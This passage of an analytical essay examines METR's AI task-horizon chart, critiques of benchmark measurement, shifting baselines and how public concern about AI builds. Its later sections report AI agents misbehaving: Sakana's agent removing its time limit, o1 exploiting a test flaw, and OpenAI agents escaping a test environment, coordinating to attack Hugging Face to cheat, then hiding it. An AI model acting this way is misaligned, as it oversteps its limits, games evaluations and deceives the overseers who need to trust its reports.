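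The ECI does not measure capability in hours, but its units depend on the S-shaped curve used to convert scores into capability. When Epoch AI tried a straight line with cut-off ends instead, it fitted the data equally well. Lewis concedes that changing the curve alters the fine detail but not the broad picture. He worries more that people keep building new benchmarks to separate the current models, so the measure changes along with the models.

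This could explain the 2024 acceleration in both the ECI and METR's horizons. Around that time, models were moving from tests of single steps to tests of long chains of steps. If a model's reliability on each step rises from 97% to 99%, its score on a single-step test barely changes, but its success rate on a task of 50 steps that must all succeed rises from 22% to 61%. Lewis finds that METR's trend steepens near the point where models finish the one-step tasks and start on HCAST. In the ECI, benchmarks released from 2024 onwards separate models about 1.5 times as sharply as older ones.

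Lewis calls his evidence far from conclusive, and the same pattern would appear if reasoning models really had improved faster. The jump from 22% to 61% is also real progress if what matters is whether an agent can finish a long job. But his argument does weaken the case for treating the ECI and the task horizon as independent evidence of the acceleration.

How much this objection matters for a warning depends on what the warning is. If a legislator plans to act when models reach 32-hour tasks, the date is the same whether the axis shows hours, logarithms or tasks solved, because rescaling the axis moves the threshold and the curve together. Predicting that date requires only that some version of the curve has been regular enough to extend, and Lewis doesn't dispute that regularity.

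Claims about pace are harder to defend. METR's finding that Anthropic is improving its models about twice as fast depends heavily on the slope of the company's version of the ECI. "Twice as fast" has a definite meaning only if a point near the top of the index represents as much progress as one lower down. The AI Futures Project moved its dates earlier largely because of that finding, so Lewis's objection applies more strongly to the newest and most alarming forecasts than to METR's original line.

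Lewis thinks that economic measures are the least bad alternative. The price people will pay for a better model shows what the improvement is worth to them, and a doubling of unemployment clearly matters. For cybersecurity, he would look at incidents and insurance premiums. I find this persuasive as advice on measuring AI's effects, but much less persuasive as advice on predicting them. Unemployment doubles after employers have replaced the workers, and premiums rise after insurers have begun to worry. A benchmark gives earlier notice because it tests models before most people use them, but for the same reason, its results are hard to interpret.

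### Beyond the measured range

In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, an October reanalysis of METR's data, the statisticians Drew Nguyen and William Fithian replaced METR's straight line between human time and task difficulty with one that could bend. Using 228 tasks and 26 models, they found a flat stretch between 2 and 30 minutes, which means that equal multiples of task length are not equal steps in difficulty there.

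The new method changed the estimates most for models with METR horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, and moved some of those estimates outside METR's 95% intervals. The methods give nearly the same estimates for the strongest models.

Nguyen and Fithian also calculated an ability score for each model that doesn't need converting into hours. After rescaling, these scores match METR's published horizons almost perfectly, and more closely than their own corrected horizons do. METR's chart therefore seems to measure ability on these tasks well, although its values in hours are somewhat off in the middle. Nguyen and Fithian say they do not challenge the exponential growth.

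Their warning about longer tasks matters more for forecasting. METR's measured tasks stop at about 30 hours, and there is no particular reason to expect the straight relationship to continue past that. If Cotra is right that month-long projects are mostly bundles of shorter tasks, the line could go flat again, and models would pass from week-long to month-long tasks within a release or two with no unusual gain in ability. The data up to 30 hours also fit the possibility that long projects need something short ones don't. The line could then turn steep, and horizons could stall while models kept improving at the usual rate.

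Other statistical work casts more doubt on forecasts than on the past trend. Moss fitted four reasonable curves to METR's data and found that they fit equally well but give very different forecasts. METR (2026), in a March note by Alexander Barry, reports that results are becoming more sensitive to choices of method as the task set saturates. The regularization mistake had raised recent models' horizons more than older models', which changes the trend's slope as well as its level. The error was small, and correcting it lowered the recent horizons by up to 20%, or about six weeks of progress.

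### A respectable reason to wait

Some of these objections, if correct, mean less danger at a given date. If models have memorised answers, if the human timings are inflated, or if agents do much worse on a company's real work, AI is further from replacing researchers than METR's hours suggest. The effect also depends on the kind of danger. A company that wants to automate its research needs agents that are reliable, or at least easy to check. Someone attacking a computer network may be able to try a thousand times and need only one success, so a short 80% horizon does little to rule out a successful attack.

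The objections from Lewis, Moss, and Nguyen and Fithian only make the forecast less certain. A scale with unequal units, or an unknown range beyond 30 hours, can hide fast progress as easily as slow progress. Some corrections suggest greater capability. ErnestScribbler's allowance for failed human attempts lengthens every horizon, because tasks that many people failed were harder than the times from successful attempts imply.

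People who hear these objections may also count some of them twice. Witkin objects that METR timed outsiders, and Naam points to a gap between METR's hours and the companies' hours. These may be largely the same fact, so it would be a mistake to multiply a tenfold discount for one by a 33-fold discount for the other.

Suppose that work on the law that takes three years began on 20 November 2026, so that it took effect in November 2029. On METR's pace since 2023, month-long tasks arrive in August 2027, more than two years before the law. If we apply Naam's 33-fold discount in full and keep the pace, they arrive around June 2029, still about five months before the law. With the invented error that grows with task length, they arrive in January 2030, less than two months after the law takes effect. None of these dates is a reason to start later, though a much slower pace, of the kind Naam reports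 at OpenAI, would be one if it lasted.

I expect the disputes to delay action anyway. A minister who would rather not propose the law can say that experts disagree about the chart, which is true, and that better data are coming, which is usually true, without denying that AI is improving. Unlike someone who ignores smoke, the minister looks careful. Colleagues who privately find the trend convincing can't tell whether the minister doubts the measurements or is waiting for someone else to act.

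Better measurements would narrow the dispute, and they need not be expensive. The timings in the 2025 study took 2,529 hours of work. At the $50 to $100 an hour that METR paid for HCAST, that much work would cost about $126,000 to $253,000 before bonuses. Specialists might charge more, but they would finish sooner if Witkin is right.

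## The case that gradual progress makes every point look ordinary

Suppose METR paid for better timings and its critics accepted the results. The minister could no longer say that experts disagree about the chart, but might still see no reason to act this month rather than later. The newest AI model would be somewhat better than the last one, which was somewhat better than the one before, and nothing terrible followed either of those earlier releases. Better measurement doesn't solve this problem and may even make it worse, since a cleaner curve has fewer surprises.

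People's sense of what is normal drifts towards what they have recently experienced, a problem usually called a shifting baseline. With AI, people would compare each new model with the one they used last month rather than with what they thought possible five years ago. Logarithmic charts may add to the effect by showing steady doubling as a straight line. People are also bad at foreseeing exponential growth, and they tend to stop treating a task as a sign of intelligence once a machine can do it.

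### Twelve releases

If task horizons double every four months and a company releases a new model every three, each model's horizon is 2^(3/4), or about 1.68, times the last one's. After three years and twelve more releases, the horizon has doubled nine times and is 2⁹, or 512, times as long. If the starting model could do one-hour tasks, the newest can do tasks that take a person about three working months. Someone who compared each new model only with its predecessor would have seen the same moderate improvement twelve times.

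No point on this curve differs in shape from any other. If *h*(*t*) is the horizon at time *t* and *d* is the doubling time, then after a further time *s*

*h*(*t* + *s*) / *h*(*t*) = 2^(*s*/*d*).

When the task horizon grows exponentially, the ratio between its values a year apart doesn't depend on the date. With a four-month doubling time, the horizon is always eight times what it was a year earlier and an eighth of what it will be a year later. On a logarithmic axis, this growth is a straight line on which no point stands out.

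An ordinary axis helps less than one might expect. It does show a dramatic upturn, but the upturn is always at the right-hand edge, because the chart has to be tall enough for the newest point. When the top of the axis is 512 hours, the whole first year lies in the bottom 2%. Someone who drew the chart a year earlier would have seen the same upturn in the same place. Altman, in *The Gentle Singularity* (2025), makes the same observation about technological progress, writing that it "always looks vertical looking forward and flat going backwards". (Sam Altman is the chief executive of OpenAI.)

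In *The Scale of COVID-19 Graphs Affects Understanding, Attitudes, and Policy Preferences*, Alessandro Romano and colleagues (2020) showed people the same figures for coronavirus deaths on either a linear or a logarithmic scale. Those who saw the logarithmic version understood the course of the pandemic less accurately and made worse predictions. The scale also changed how worried people were and which policies they preferred. This is a problem for anyone who wants METR's chart to serve as a warning, because the logarithmic axis that lets forecasters extend the trend as a straight line is the one ordinary readers understand less well.

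However, equal ratios don't have equal consequences. The first release in the example adds 41 minutes to the horizon and the twelfth adds 208 hours. People who use AI at work notice whether a model can do something they need rather than how much its horizon has grown, and a single release can make that task possible. Andrej Karpathy changed his mind about agents when METR's measured horizon had risen by only half, less than one step in the example. So smooth progress can still feel sudden to someone whose work is just beyond what the last model could do.

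### Guessing too low

Willem Wagenaar and Sabato Sagaria reported the classic experiments on exponential growth bias in *Misperception of Exponential Growth* (1975). They gave people the start of an exponential series, as numbers or as a graph, and asked them to extend it by intuition. It was not unusual for two thirds of the participants to give answers below a tenth of the correct value. Neither instructions about exponential growth nor everyday experience with things that grow improved the answers.

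Someone who guessed a tenth of the correct value for the invented trend after three years would expect horizons of 51 hours. Horizons pass 51 hours after about 23 months, so that person would think they had 13 months more than they did. That is a serious mistake when a law takes three years.

This bias may make progress look ordinary because each surprise is small and no larger than the last. People who always guess too low should find that every new model beats their expectations, but they might not become more alarmed over time. Suppose someone expects each release to add as many hours as the last one did. After going from 1 hour to 1.68, this person expects 2.36 and gets 2.83, which is 20% more than expected. Every later surprise is also 20%, because the ratio between releases stays the same. A 20% surprise is easy to dismiss, and it is far smaller than METR's margin of error for a single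 model. But if the same person had extended the first step in a straight line for three years, the forecast would have been 9 hours, which is too low by a factor of 56.

So people can show both the bias and the shifting baseline if they adjust to the latest level but not to the rate of growth. Participants in the experiments made only one long extrapolation, though, and people who keep getting new data might eventually learn the rate. Wagenaar and Sagaria's result about everyday experience gives some reason to doubt they would learn it quickly.

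### Getting used to the weather

The best evidence about how fast baselines shift comes from climate research. In *Rapidly declining remarkability of temperature anomalies may obscure public perception*, Moore, Obradovich and colleagues (2019) used Twitter to find out how long unusual weather keeps seeming unusual. They collected 2.18 billion tweets posted by 12.8 million users in the continental United States between March 2014 and November 2016, and picked out the ones containing weather words. They then compared the number of weather tweets in each county each week with that week's temperature and with the county's temperatures for the same week of the year over the previous fifteen years.

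Because temperatures had shifted by different amounts in different places and seasons, the researchers could compare people experiencing an unusual temperature for the first time with people who had experienced it year after year. They also controlled for rain, humidity, cloud cover and the number of Twitter users.

People tweeted more about the weather when a cold week was colder, or a hot and humid week hotter, than that time of year used to be. The extra tweets disappeared in places that had seen the same cold anomaly for more than five years in a row. People seemed to base their idea of normal on the weather of two to eight years earlier, especially two to four years earlier. They stopped commenting on unusual heat even faster, although the estimates for heat are less precise.

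Moore and colleagues tested whether people had stopped mentioning unusual weather because they had adapted to it, for instance by buying warmer coats or air conditioners. They scored the mood of tweets that did not mention the weather and found that extreme temperatures still worsened it after five to ten years of repetition. As Moore says in Kerlin's *Tweets Tell Scientists How Quickly We Normalize Unusual Weather*, extreme temperatures "still make people miserable, but they stop talking about it".

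The researchers then applied this moving baseline to forty simulations of the American climate under high emissions. The warming by 2100 is very large relative to a fixed period, but a typical year is only slightly warm relative to what people would be used to by then, and 26% of years are cooler than expected.

This is a careful study of a huge sample, but the tweets span less than three years, so Moore and colleagues inferred how people adjust from differences between places and seasons, not by following the same people over time. The number of tweets also measures what people think is worth saying, which may not match what they believe or how they vote. In a simple first check, however, they found that belief in climate change was related to recent anomalies, measured from the moving baseline, and said the link needed more work.

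Other studies find shifting baselines in many places, mostly over longer periods. In *Global synthesis indicates widespread occurrence of shifting baseline syndrome*, Soga and Gaston (2024) reviewed 73 studies that compared how people of different ages or levels of experience judge the state of nature. Older people had the higher baseline in 55 of the 64 measures with a clear direction. Another 13 measures were unclear or conflicting. The count doesn't reflect the size of each effect, and Soga and Gaston warn that fisheries researchers who found no difference may not have published. Most of the people studied were fishers, farmers and others who live off the land or sea. The main cause is also different, because young fishers never saw the catches that older ones remember, while almost every adult who uses AI today can remember a time before ChatGPT.

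Evidence from newspapers is more mixed. In *Shifting headlines?*, Francis, Howard and colleagues (2019) gathered 266 English-language articles from 1869 to 2015 with headlines that called a caught fish "giant", "monster" or something similar. They divided each fish's size by the largest size on record for its species. If reporters' standards had slipped as fish got smaller, this ratio should have fallen over time. It did fall among the longest fish, species at high risk of extinction, and rare giants such as whale sharks and manta rays. But it did not fall for gamefish or oceanic sharks, and there was no trend in weight across all species. Some of these groups were small, with only 25 gamefish measured by length, so the study could have missed a modest decline. The results may differ because anglers keep official records for gamefish, which give reporters a fixed standard to check against.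 If so, METR's chart might provide a similar standard for AI, since it keeps the old scores visible.

### Floods and records

Moore and colleagues suggested that storms, floods and wildfires might be harder to get used to than average temperatures. Later work only partly supports this. Young, Arthur and Williams (2025), in *The linguistic and emotional effects of weather on UK social media users*, cite research finding that people remark less on extreme weather as it becomes more frequent.

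On the other hand, Moore and Obradovich (2020), in *Using remarkability to define coastal flooding thresholds*, found that people notice a slowly rising quantity when it starts to get in their way. They compared 473,000 tweets about flooding with tide heights in 237 American coastal counties. The number of tweets changed little until the tide reached a certain height, then climbed steeply. The threshold varied by county. On one stretch of the Texas coast, people complained of cancelled school and unsafe roads. Karpathy's change of mind about coding agents looks more like this threshold response than like the slow forgetting of cold winters.

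A gradual trend can also produce an event by breaking a record. *Record-breaking heat days disproportionately influence heat perceptions* reports that, among 1,605 people surveyed, those who had lived through more record-hot days in 2022 rated the year's heat as more severe. The record days had no significant effect on belief in climate change. Records are likely to have even less effect in AI, because nearly every leading model sets one when capabilities rise steadily, whereas temperatures go up and down, so heat records are fairly rare.

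The larger difficulty in applying the climate studies to AI is that AI changes much faster. Suppose that local temperatures rise by half a degree per decade and that people's idea of normal is four years old on average. This year is then only 0.2 degrees warmer than normal, too little to notice among ordinary fluctuations. If AI task horizons double every four months, today's horizon is 4,096 times the normal one with a four-year-old baseline, and still eight times with a one-year-old baseline. For new models to look ordinary, people would have to reset their expectations at almost every release, about sixteen times faster than in the weather example. They may well do so, since people easily get used to a tool they use every day, but the Twitter data can't establish that they do.

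### A lake that freezes or doesn't

If people overlook gradual change, they might notice it more when a chart makes it look abrupt. Liu, Snell and colleagues (2025) tested this idea in *Binary climate data visuals amplify perceived impact of climate change*. The idea came partly from the town of Princeton, where Grace Liu was a student. *Informing the Boiling Frog*, the team's account, explains that the town had escaped the dramatic effects of climate change, but its lake had stopped freezing and people missed the skating.

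In the main experiment, participants read about a fictional town with cold winters and a tradition of skating on the lake. One group saw a graph of the average winter temperature from 1939 to 2019. The other saw only whether the lake had frozen each winter. The researchers matched the correlations in the two data sets so that neither graph showed a stronger trend. They asked both groups how much climate change had affected the town.

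Across experiments with 799 people, those who saw the lake's freezing record gave higher ratings than those who saw temperatures, by 0.40 standard deviations (95% interval 0.26 to 0.54). If the ratings follow a bell curve, a random person from the lake group would give a higher rating than a random person from the temperature group about 61% of the time. SciComm Bites' *Graphs that make the frog jump* gives the averages as 7.5 and 6.6 out of 10 for the fictional town, and 7.8 and 6.7 when the researchers used records from real lakes. The lake group also thought the temperature had risen more, although only the other group had seen the temperatures.

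The team suspected that the yes-or-no record creates an illusion of a sudden shift. In a follow-up with 398 people, 73% of those who saw the freezing record thought the pattern changed at a particular point, compared with 56% of those who saw temperatures. The freezing-record group also agreed more closely on when the change happened. Rachit Dubey, one of the researchers, told Grist, "We are not hoodwinking people", since both graphs represent the same warming. That is fair, but many participants came away believing in a jump that was not in the underlying trend.

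Striking graphics can also mislead, and their effect may fade. *Know Your Stripes?* tested the "climate stripes", which show each year as a coloured band, and found no evidence that they made people's knowledge of temperature changes more accurate. People seeing them for the first time overestimated the warming by more than others did. That overestimate may be a temporary effect of first viewing, so people may get used to the chart just as they get used to changes in the weather.

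The lake experiment supports the view that a smooth curve makes a change look smaller than it is. But the temperature group still gave an average rating of 6.6 out of 10, so the gradual graph did not make the change seem negligible. Both groups also saw eighty years of data at once, whereas people experience AI progress one release at a time, without the earlier points in view. The result is therefore a better guide to how a minister will read METR's chart than to how the public will react to the next model. It also concerns ratings, and the team leaves open whether higher ratings lead to action.

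The same design would suit AI. One group could see the task horizon of the best model in each quarter, and another could see whether that model finished each of several week-long jobs. A yes-or-no threshold like this might also help people agree in advance on when to act, even if it didn't make them more alarmed.

### Used to AI, or ignoring it

Altman's essay is now the standard statement of the idea that people get used to AI. He writes that after some initial shock, "most of us are pretty used to it". His example is that people were amazed that AI could write a beautiful paragraph, then quickly began to wonder when it would write a beautiful novel. He writes, "This is how the singularity goes: wonders become routine, and then table stakes." (The singularity is the point at which AI surpasses people and progress becomes very fast.) He considers this good news and expects living through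 it to feel "impressive but manageable".

Altman offers no data, and his company benefits if the public stays calm. Faster, Please!'s *Sam Altman's 'gentle singularity' message to an anxious public* suggests that he may have been trying to calm people. Its author, who has some sympathy for the gentle view, cites a Pew survey in which 17% of Americans viewed AI positively, and argues that presenting superintelligence as arriving gradually makes radical change easier to accept.

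In *The Dream of a Gentle Singularity*, Zvi Mowshowitz replies that people aren't used to AI at all. They are busy, so they find one or two easy uses, ignore the rest, and tell themselves they are used to it. He writes about AI for a living and admits that even he hadn't found time to work out everything the latest models could do.

The people in Moore's study had felt the cold for five winters, but someone who has never watched an agent work has had no chance to get used to what agents can do. That person probably still judges AI by a chatbot they tried two years ago, so a good demonstration could surprise them a great deal. People who use agents every day would keep adjusting their baseline, and they include many of those best placed to give the warning.

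Mowshowitz also thinks the present calm is just "how exponentials work". A technology makes the world look strange once it exists, but being close to building it changes very little. If he is right, people who see nothing extraordinary around them are mostly right about the present, and their mistake is to assume next year will be similar.

### Once a machine has done it

People stopped counting solved tasks as signs of intelligence long before any of these charts existed. Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, collected examples in *Sakana, Strawberry, and Scary AI* (2024). In the 1970s, some scientists thought that beating people at chess would show intelligence. Then Deep Blue beat the world champion in 1997 by searching through enormous numbers of moves, and chess no longer seemed like a good test. In the 2010s, the test was Winograd schemas, the pronoun puzzles that came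 up when Yudkowsky questioned his panel. One of OpenAI's GPT models solved them easily, and getting pronouns right no longer seemed essential to thought. AI went on to produce art, poetry and new mathematical proofs, each in a way that left room for doubt.

Alexander accepts three explanations. Imitating intelligence may be easier than anyone expected. People may be too proud to admit that a machine is intelligent. Or intelligence may always consist of parts that look unintelligent once someone understands them, such as search and statistics. If the first or third explanation is right, people who revise their view of a test after a machine passes it have learned something. ELIZA, a simple chatbot from the 1960s, fooled some of its users, but it would have been silly to conclude from this that machines could think.

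Alexander then applies the argument to danger. Around 2010, people who worried about AI could easily have named the warning signs: an AI would lie to its users, edit its own code to remove restrictions, or hack its way out of a test. By 2024 there were examples of each. Sakana's "AI scientist" had removed a time limit set by its developers. OpenAI's o1, also called Strawberry, couldn't reach a file during a hacking test because its testers had set the test up badly, so it exploited another of their errors to get the file. Both incidents had dull explanations, which Alexander found convincing. He worries that there will always be such an explanation, and that "nothing will ever seem scary after a real AI does it".

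This is a strong argument against relying on milestones, but it applies to sudden progress as well as gradual progress. Deep Blue's victory was a single, famous event on a known date, and people explained it away too. If this habit is as strong as Alexander fears, a sudden leap would produce no more agreement than a smooth curve. METR's chart may be slightly less vulnerable to the habit than chess was, because the chart never depended on one task. Anyone can say that debugging a simulation turned out not to need intelligence, but it is harder to say this about 228 tasks at once, and harder still once models also solve the next, longer set.

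An incident in July 2026 partly tested Alexander's claim that *nothing* would seem scary. An AI agent broke out of the environment in which OpenAI was testing it and attacked another company's platform to cheat. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here*, reports that the incident caused panic among people who already feared advanced AI, while others called it a marketing stunt. Brian Jackson, an analyst at Info-Tech Research Group, pointed out that the agent was pursuing a task that people had given it, and that OpenAI could still shut it down. His explanation is reasonable and is the kind Alexander predicted, but the incident did scare some people, contrary to Alexander's claim.

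### Bored or afraid

In his September essay *The AI Apocalypse is Extremely Boring Now*, Robbins (2026) argues that most British people were never very worried about AI, not that they were once afraid and got used to it, as the title seems to suggest. He looked for fear among the public because some of his friends had begun to believe that an apocalypse was coming, and a group of peers and MPs had asked the prime minister to ban superintelligence. People do respond when surveys raise the dangers of AI, but the subject had not featured in the Ipsos Issues Index, which asks people what worries them without suggesting answers.

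This is weak evidence for a shifting baseline, because people can't get used to an alarm they never felt. But it does suggest that a chart could keep rising for years without most voters noticing.

Americans sound worried about AI when asked directly. SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026) describes a YouGov survey of 1,770 adults from October 2025, in which 53% thought it at least somewhat likely that AI would destroy humanity. In the same survey, 85% of those who had used chatbots found them at least somewhat helpful. Using a chatbot doesn't show that someone's fear is insincere, since one person giving up chatbots would not make anyone safer, though SmarterArticles treats the combination as a puzzle.

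To show that Moore's result applies here, and that people still dislike something they have stopped mentioning, one would need evidence that the same people used to mention it more. The Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy's *Why Did We Stop Talking About The AI Apocalypse?* (2026) gives an impression of such a decline. It says that more than 30,000 people signed a letter in 2023 calling for a pause in AI development, and that "we moved on" and began using AI for work, school and children's birthday parties.

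That was in March. By mid-September, after a run of resignations and warnings from staff at the leading labs, Siegler (2026), in *AI's "No Fate" Future*, wrote that the fear was "going mainstream" and that his family kept messaging him about it. His family is a small sample, and Robbins reached nearly the opposite conclusion about Britain five days later. Still, if people's baseline only ever drifted towards the present, we would not expect their concern to revive. Public attention to AI seems to come and go, and it returned in September because people spoke out, not because of a new benchmark or task-horizon result.

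In *The Expendables*, published on 1 December, the comedian Michael Ian Black (2026) says he had been skimming headlines about AI without forming much of an opinion until computer systems began crashing, AI proved the Riemann hypothesis, and he saw an AI-generated trailer for a film that doesn't exist. The trailer was so well made that he started to fear for his own job. By the time he wrote the post, he had spent about a week reading about where AI was heading. Under a still from the trailer, he wrote that it would have been impossible ten years ago and that "Now it's just slop."

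## The case that concern can build without a single event

In her 2021 essay, Grace argues that people usually come to take a danger seriously the way Michael Ian Black did, after several things in a row, none of which would have been an alarm by itself. She agrees with about half of Yudkowsky's argument, and tentatively accepts that fear of looking foolish holds people back. But she doubts that people are waiting for an alarm or need one, because even fire alarms don't seem to work the way he describes.

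### Alarms that people ignore

A filmed rerun of the 1968 smoke experiment added a fire alarm. The person who was alone still jumped up to investigate, and the people sitting with calm actors still stayed in their seats. In another filmed test with only an alarm, people waited to be told what to do, and readily obeyed a person in a vest. Grace also mentions a 1979 Woolworths fire that killed ten people, all in the restaurant. Some diners had reportedly been unwilling to leave before finishing or paying, though she isn't sure how well supported that explanation is. If people often ignore alarms, and everyone knows it, an alarm can't easily make it common knowledge that leaving is acceptable.

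She thinks alarms work in several other ways. They wake people who are asleep and make a noise that people want to get away from. In a school or university residence, anyone who stays will annoy somebody in authority. An alarm also makes it look sensible to get up and investigate. Without one, someone who gets up because they think they smell smoke may seem jumpy.

Each of these can help a little, one person at a time, without freeing everyone from embarrassment at the same moment. In Grace's AI example, it is easier to ask whether someone has seen what GPT-3 can do than to announce that AI seems scary. METR's chart fits Grace's description much better than it fits Yudkowsky's. An official who wants to raise the subject can cite a published number that doesn't depend on their own judgment.

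Grace looks at other dangers and finds plenty of caution but hardly any fire alarms. In most cases she sees "accumulating evidence and escalating discussion and brave people calling the problem early". She knows of no event that made concern about climate change respectable. For the ozone layer, the closest thing to an alarm was a 1976 report by the US National Academy of Sciences, which seems to have led several countries to ban CFCs, but presumably a smaller group was already worried and had gone looking for evidence. Concern about recombinant DNA began with a few people and grew until the Asilomar conference, and some scientists opposed it to the end. Her best candidate for an alarm about nuclear weapons is Hiroshima, though it is unclear what responding to it would have meant.

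Grace admits that this is a quick survey, and the ozone case supports her argument less than it seems to. Concern had built gradually, but a startling discovery came before the treaty. Scientists reported the hole over Antarctica in 1985, and governments agreed on the Montreal Protocol in 1987, eleven years after the academy's report. Concern about AI could build as Grace describes and still build too slowly, because the central forecasts from February 2026 put month-long AI tasks only 14 to 25 months away.

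One reader replied to Grace that alarms can be rare and their absence still very harmful. Setting up a way to make a danger common knowledge takes resources, so most dangers don't have one. On this view, Chernobyl, the loss of the space shuttle Challenger and the spread of Covid-19 are examples of what happens without an alarm. A list of disasters can't show how often the gradual build-up of concern fails, because it leaves out the dangers that people dealt with in time. But Grace is closer to the reader's position than she first appears, since she concedes that the gradual process "doesn't look obviously up to the challenge" and points out that people build fire alarms and could build one for AI.

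The original smoke experiment gives some idea of how much being in a group suppresses reactions. If students in groups of three had each been as likely to react as those who sat alone, at least one person would have reacted in 1 − 0.25³, or 98%, of the groups. Someone reacted in only three of the eight groups. The sample is small, but the drop is large, though far from a complete failure to react.

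### Waiting for one more person

The sociologist Mark Granovetter's *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (1978) helps explain how both sides could be right. In its model, each person in a crowd has a threshold, the number of other people who must act before that person will. Suppose that 100 people have thresholds of 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 99. The person with a threshold of 0 acts without any prompting, which leads the person with a threshold of 1 to act. Those two are enough for the person with a threshold of 2, and the chain continues until all 100 have acted.

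If one person's threshold rises from 1 to 2, the first person still acts, but everyone else is waiting for at least two people to act, so nobody follows.

In general, let *F*(*n*) be the number of people whose threshold is at most *n*. Once *n* people have acted, *F*(*n*) are willing to, and the process stops at the first point where

*F*(*n*) = *n*.

In the first crowd, *F*(*n*) is *n* + 1 until everyone has acted, so there is always one more person ready to join. In the second, *F*(1) is 1, so only one person acts. The average threshold is 49.5 in the first crowd and 49.51 in the second. Granovetter's example was a riot, and he noted that a newspaper would probably describe the first crowd as radicals and the second as solid citizens watching one troublemaker, though 99 of the 100 people have the same thresholds in both.

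Grace's brave people have low thresholds, and in the first crowd a few of them are enough to get the others to act. Her critic fears a crowd like the second. A pollster who measured average willingness to act could not tell the two crowds apart.

In the model, a chart could also change many minds without any visible result. Suppose one person in a crowd of 100 acts unprompted, and each of the other 99 waits until 30 people have acted. A convincing chart lowers all 99 thresholds from 30 to 10, but still only one person acts. Then an incident frightens ten of the others into acting. Eleven people have now acted, so the remaining 89 follow. Had the same incident come before the chart, it would have moved only those ten.

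Everyone who watched this crowd would credit the incident, although it would not have moved the crowd without the chart. This makes it hard to tell in real cases whether a trend or an event moved people. The model also greatly simplifies reality by assuming that everyone can see how many others have acted and that each person counts equally. In practice, one large AI company slowing down would matter far more than one voter writing a letter.

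### Who uses the METR chart

US officials had access to the trend before most of the public did. In March 2025, in a comment on the government's planned AI Action Plan, METR described forthcoming research in which the time horizon had grown more than a hundredfold in five years, to over 30 minutes. METR wrote that if the trend continued, AI would be able to do month-long tasks within five years. The research came out days later, and by 20 March the Center for AI Policy was explaining it to policymakers in *The Rapid Rise of Autonomous AI* (2025). According to *The METR Chart and Exponential AI Progress*, the chart has since become a key reference for the International AI Safety Report, a large synthesis of research on AI capabilities and risks.

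In these cases the trend itself raised concern, since the documents are about the measurements and not about any accident. But that concern led to more documents, and a law or binding decision that an official has attributed to the chart is much harder to find.

The chart reached a wider audience in February 2026, when METR published its first estimate for Claude Opus 4.6. *AI is developing so fast it is becoming hard to measure* (2026), a Sky News report carried by Coast FM, said the mood in the tech world had gone "from feverish to panicked". One METR researcher told old college friends that the coming years would be more chaotic than anything in their lifetimes. Another, Joel Becker, had stopped paying into a pension since understanding the trend. He also said that METR was "increasingly nervous" about the measurements it published. Within weeks, METR corrected its Opus 4.6 estimate downwards.

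Becker made the pension decision because of a trend. The panic is harder to classify, because it followed a model's release and score, but the score was alarming only in comparison with earlier ones. It made news largely because it was above the trend line. A score exactly on the line would have been better evidence that progress was predictable, but would probably have got less attention. If the chart alarms people mainly when it surprises them, steady progress will not alarm them much. The report also described AI as getting "twice as good" about every seven months, which is a natural misreading of a chart that measures tasks by how long they take people.

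By April the chart had become an obsession for researchers and investors, according to *How do you measure an AI boom?* (2026), a New York Times article that ran in The Star. Among them it may be close to common knowledge, since the people who follow it know that their colleagues and rivals do too. But they disagree about what it means. Optimists cited it as evidence that AGI was close, and people worried about safety cited it as evidence of an approaching catastrophe. Even METR's own research leaders, who all knew the chart well and knew that the others did, gave different answers when the reporter asked how likely AI was to start rapidly improving itself that year. Their estimates ranged from less than 1% to around 10%.

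Investors are the clearest case of a group acting on the curve. *Measuring is not enough anymore*, an essay by someone who built one of METR's tasks, quotes the venture capital firm Sequoia, which in January 2026 called agents' performance on long tasks the exponential curve to bet on. The essay argues that the chart has been more useful to investors and AI companies than to the public, and has probably increased the danger by attracting money. It compares the chart to Moore's law, the prediction that the number of components on a chip would grow at a steady rate, which held partly because each chip company invested enough to keep up.

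How much the chart added is uncertain. AI companies were already spending heavily in early 2025, and one commenter pointed out that the models that first established the trend came out before anyone could have aimed for it. Still, investors' behavior shows that a gradual curve can prompt people to act together without an alarm. Investors have a much easier decision than AI companies do. An investor who moves before the others may make more money, while a company that slows down before its rivals expects to lose, so the same chart can prompt investors to act without prompting companies to slow down.

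### The hearing in September

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack* (Liu, 2026) reports that the incident was the central example at a Senate subcommittee hearing on "rogue AI" on 30 September. METR's president, Chris Painter, testified that OpenAI had launched about 10,000 agents in a cybersecurity evaluation. Roughly 1,200 of them joined a shared message board, and about 700 took part in the break-in. Some spent days trying to hide that they had cheated.

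The incident clearly shaped the hearing, which came eighteen months after METR had first described the trend to the government. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the AI testing organisation Apollo Research, called the recent incidents "our warning shots". But the witnesses also cited trends. Hobbhahn's *On Testifying on Misaligned AI in the U.S. Senate* (2026) describes a test in which Claude had to speed up the code for training a small model. It made the code three times faster in May 2025 and 52 times faster in April 2026. Kokotajlo's *Senate Testimony Sept 2026* (2026) says that the group that attacked Hugging Face was about a thousand strong, and that companies that automated AI research would have groups hundreds of times larger. He again gave even odds that this automation would happen by the end of 2028.

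So the incident drew the senators' attention to the trends, much as the ten frightened people did in the invented crowd. It is unclear whether the trends had made the senators more ready to respond. A break-in by hundreds of AI agents might have led to a hearing even without METR's chart.

Although the incident had a known date and a named victim, the senators left the hearing without agreeing on how to respond. Josh Hawley, who chaired it, wanted companies to pay for the damage their systems cause. Gary Peters and Joni Ernst worried that slowing down would let China get ahead, while Ruben Gallego doubted that the Chinese government, which controls its internet so tightly, would let AI agents operate unchecked. Kokotajlo wanted OpenAI and Anthropic to cut the share of their computing power that goes to AI research from around half to about 10%.

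Public knowledge of incidents depends on disclosure, as the curves do. Andy Kim, the subcommittee's senior Democrat, worried that many incidents may never become public. Kokotajlo testified that there had been several groups of rogue agents, and that OpenAI let METR investigate only one incident and gave it six days on site.

On 23 November, the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, called on countries to develop a global framework for managing AI risks within a year, with independent oversight, as Al Jazeera reported in *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year* (2026). His call came three days after the announcement of the Riemann proof and METR's update on task horizons, and less than two months after the Senate hearing. The dates don't show whether any of these prompted him.

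### What moved public opinion

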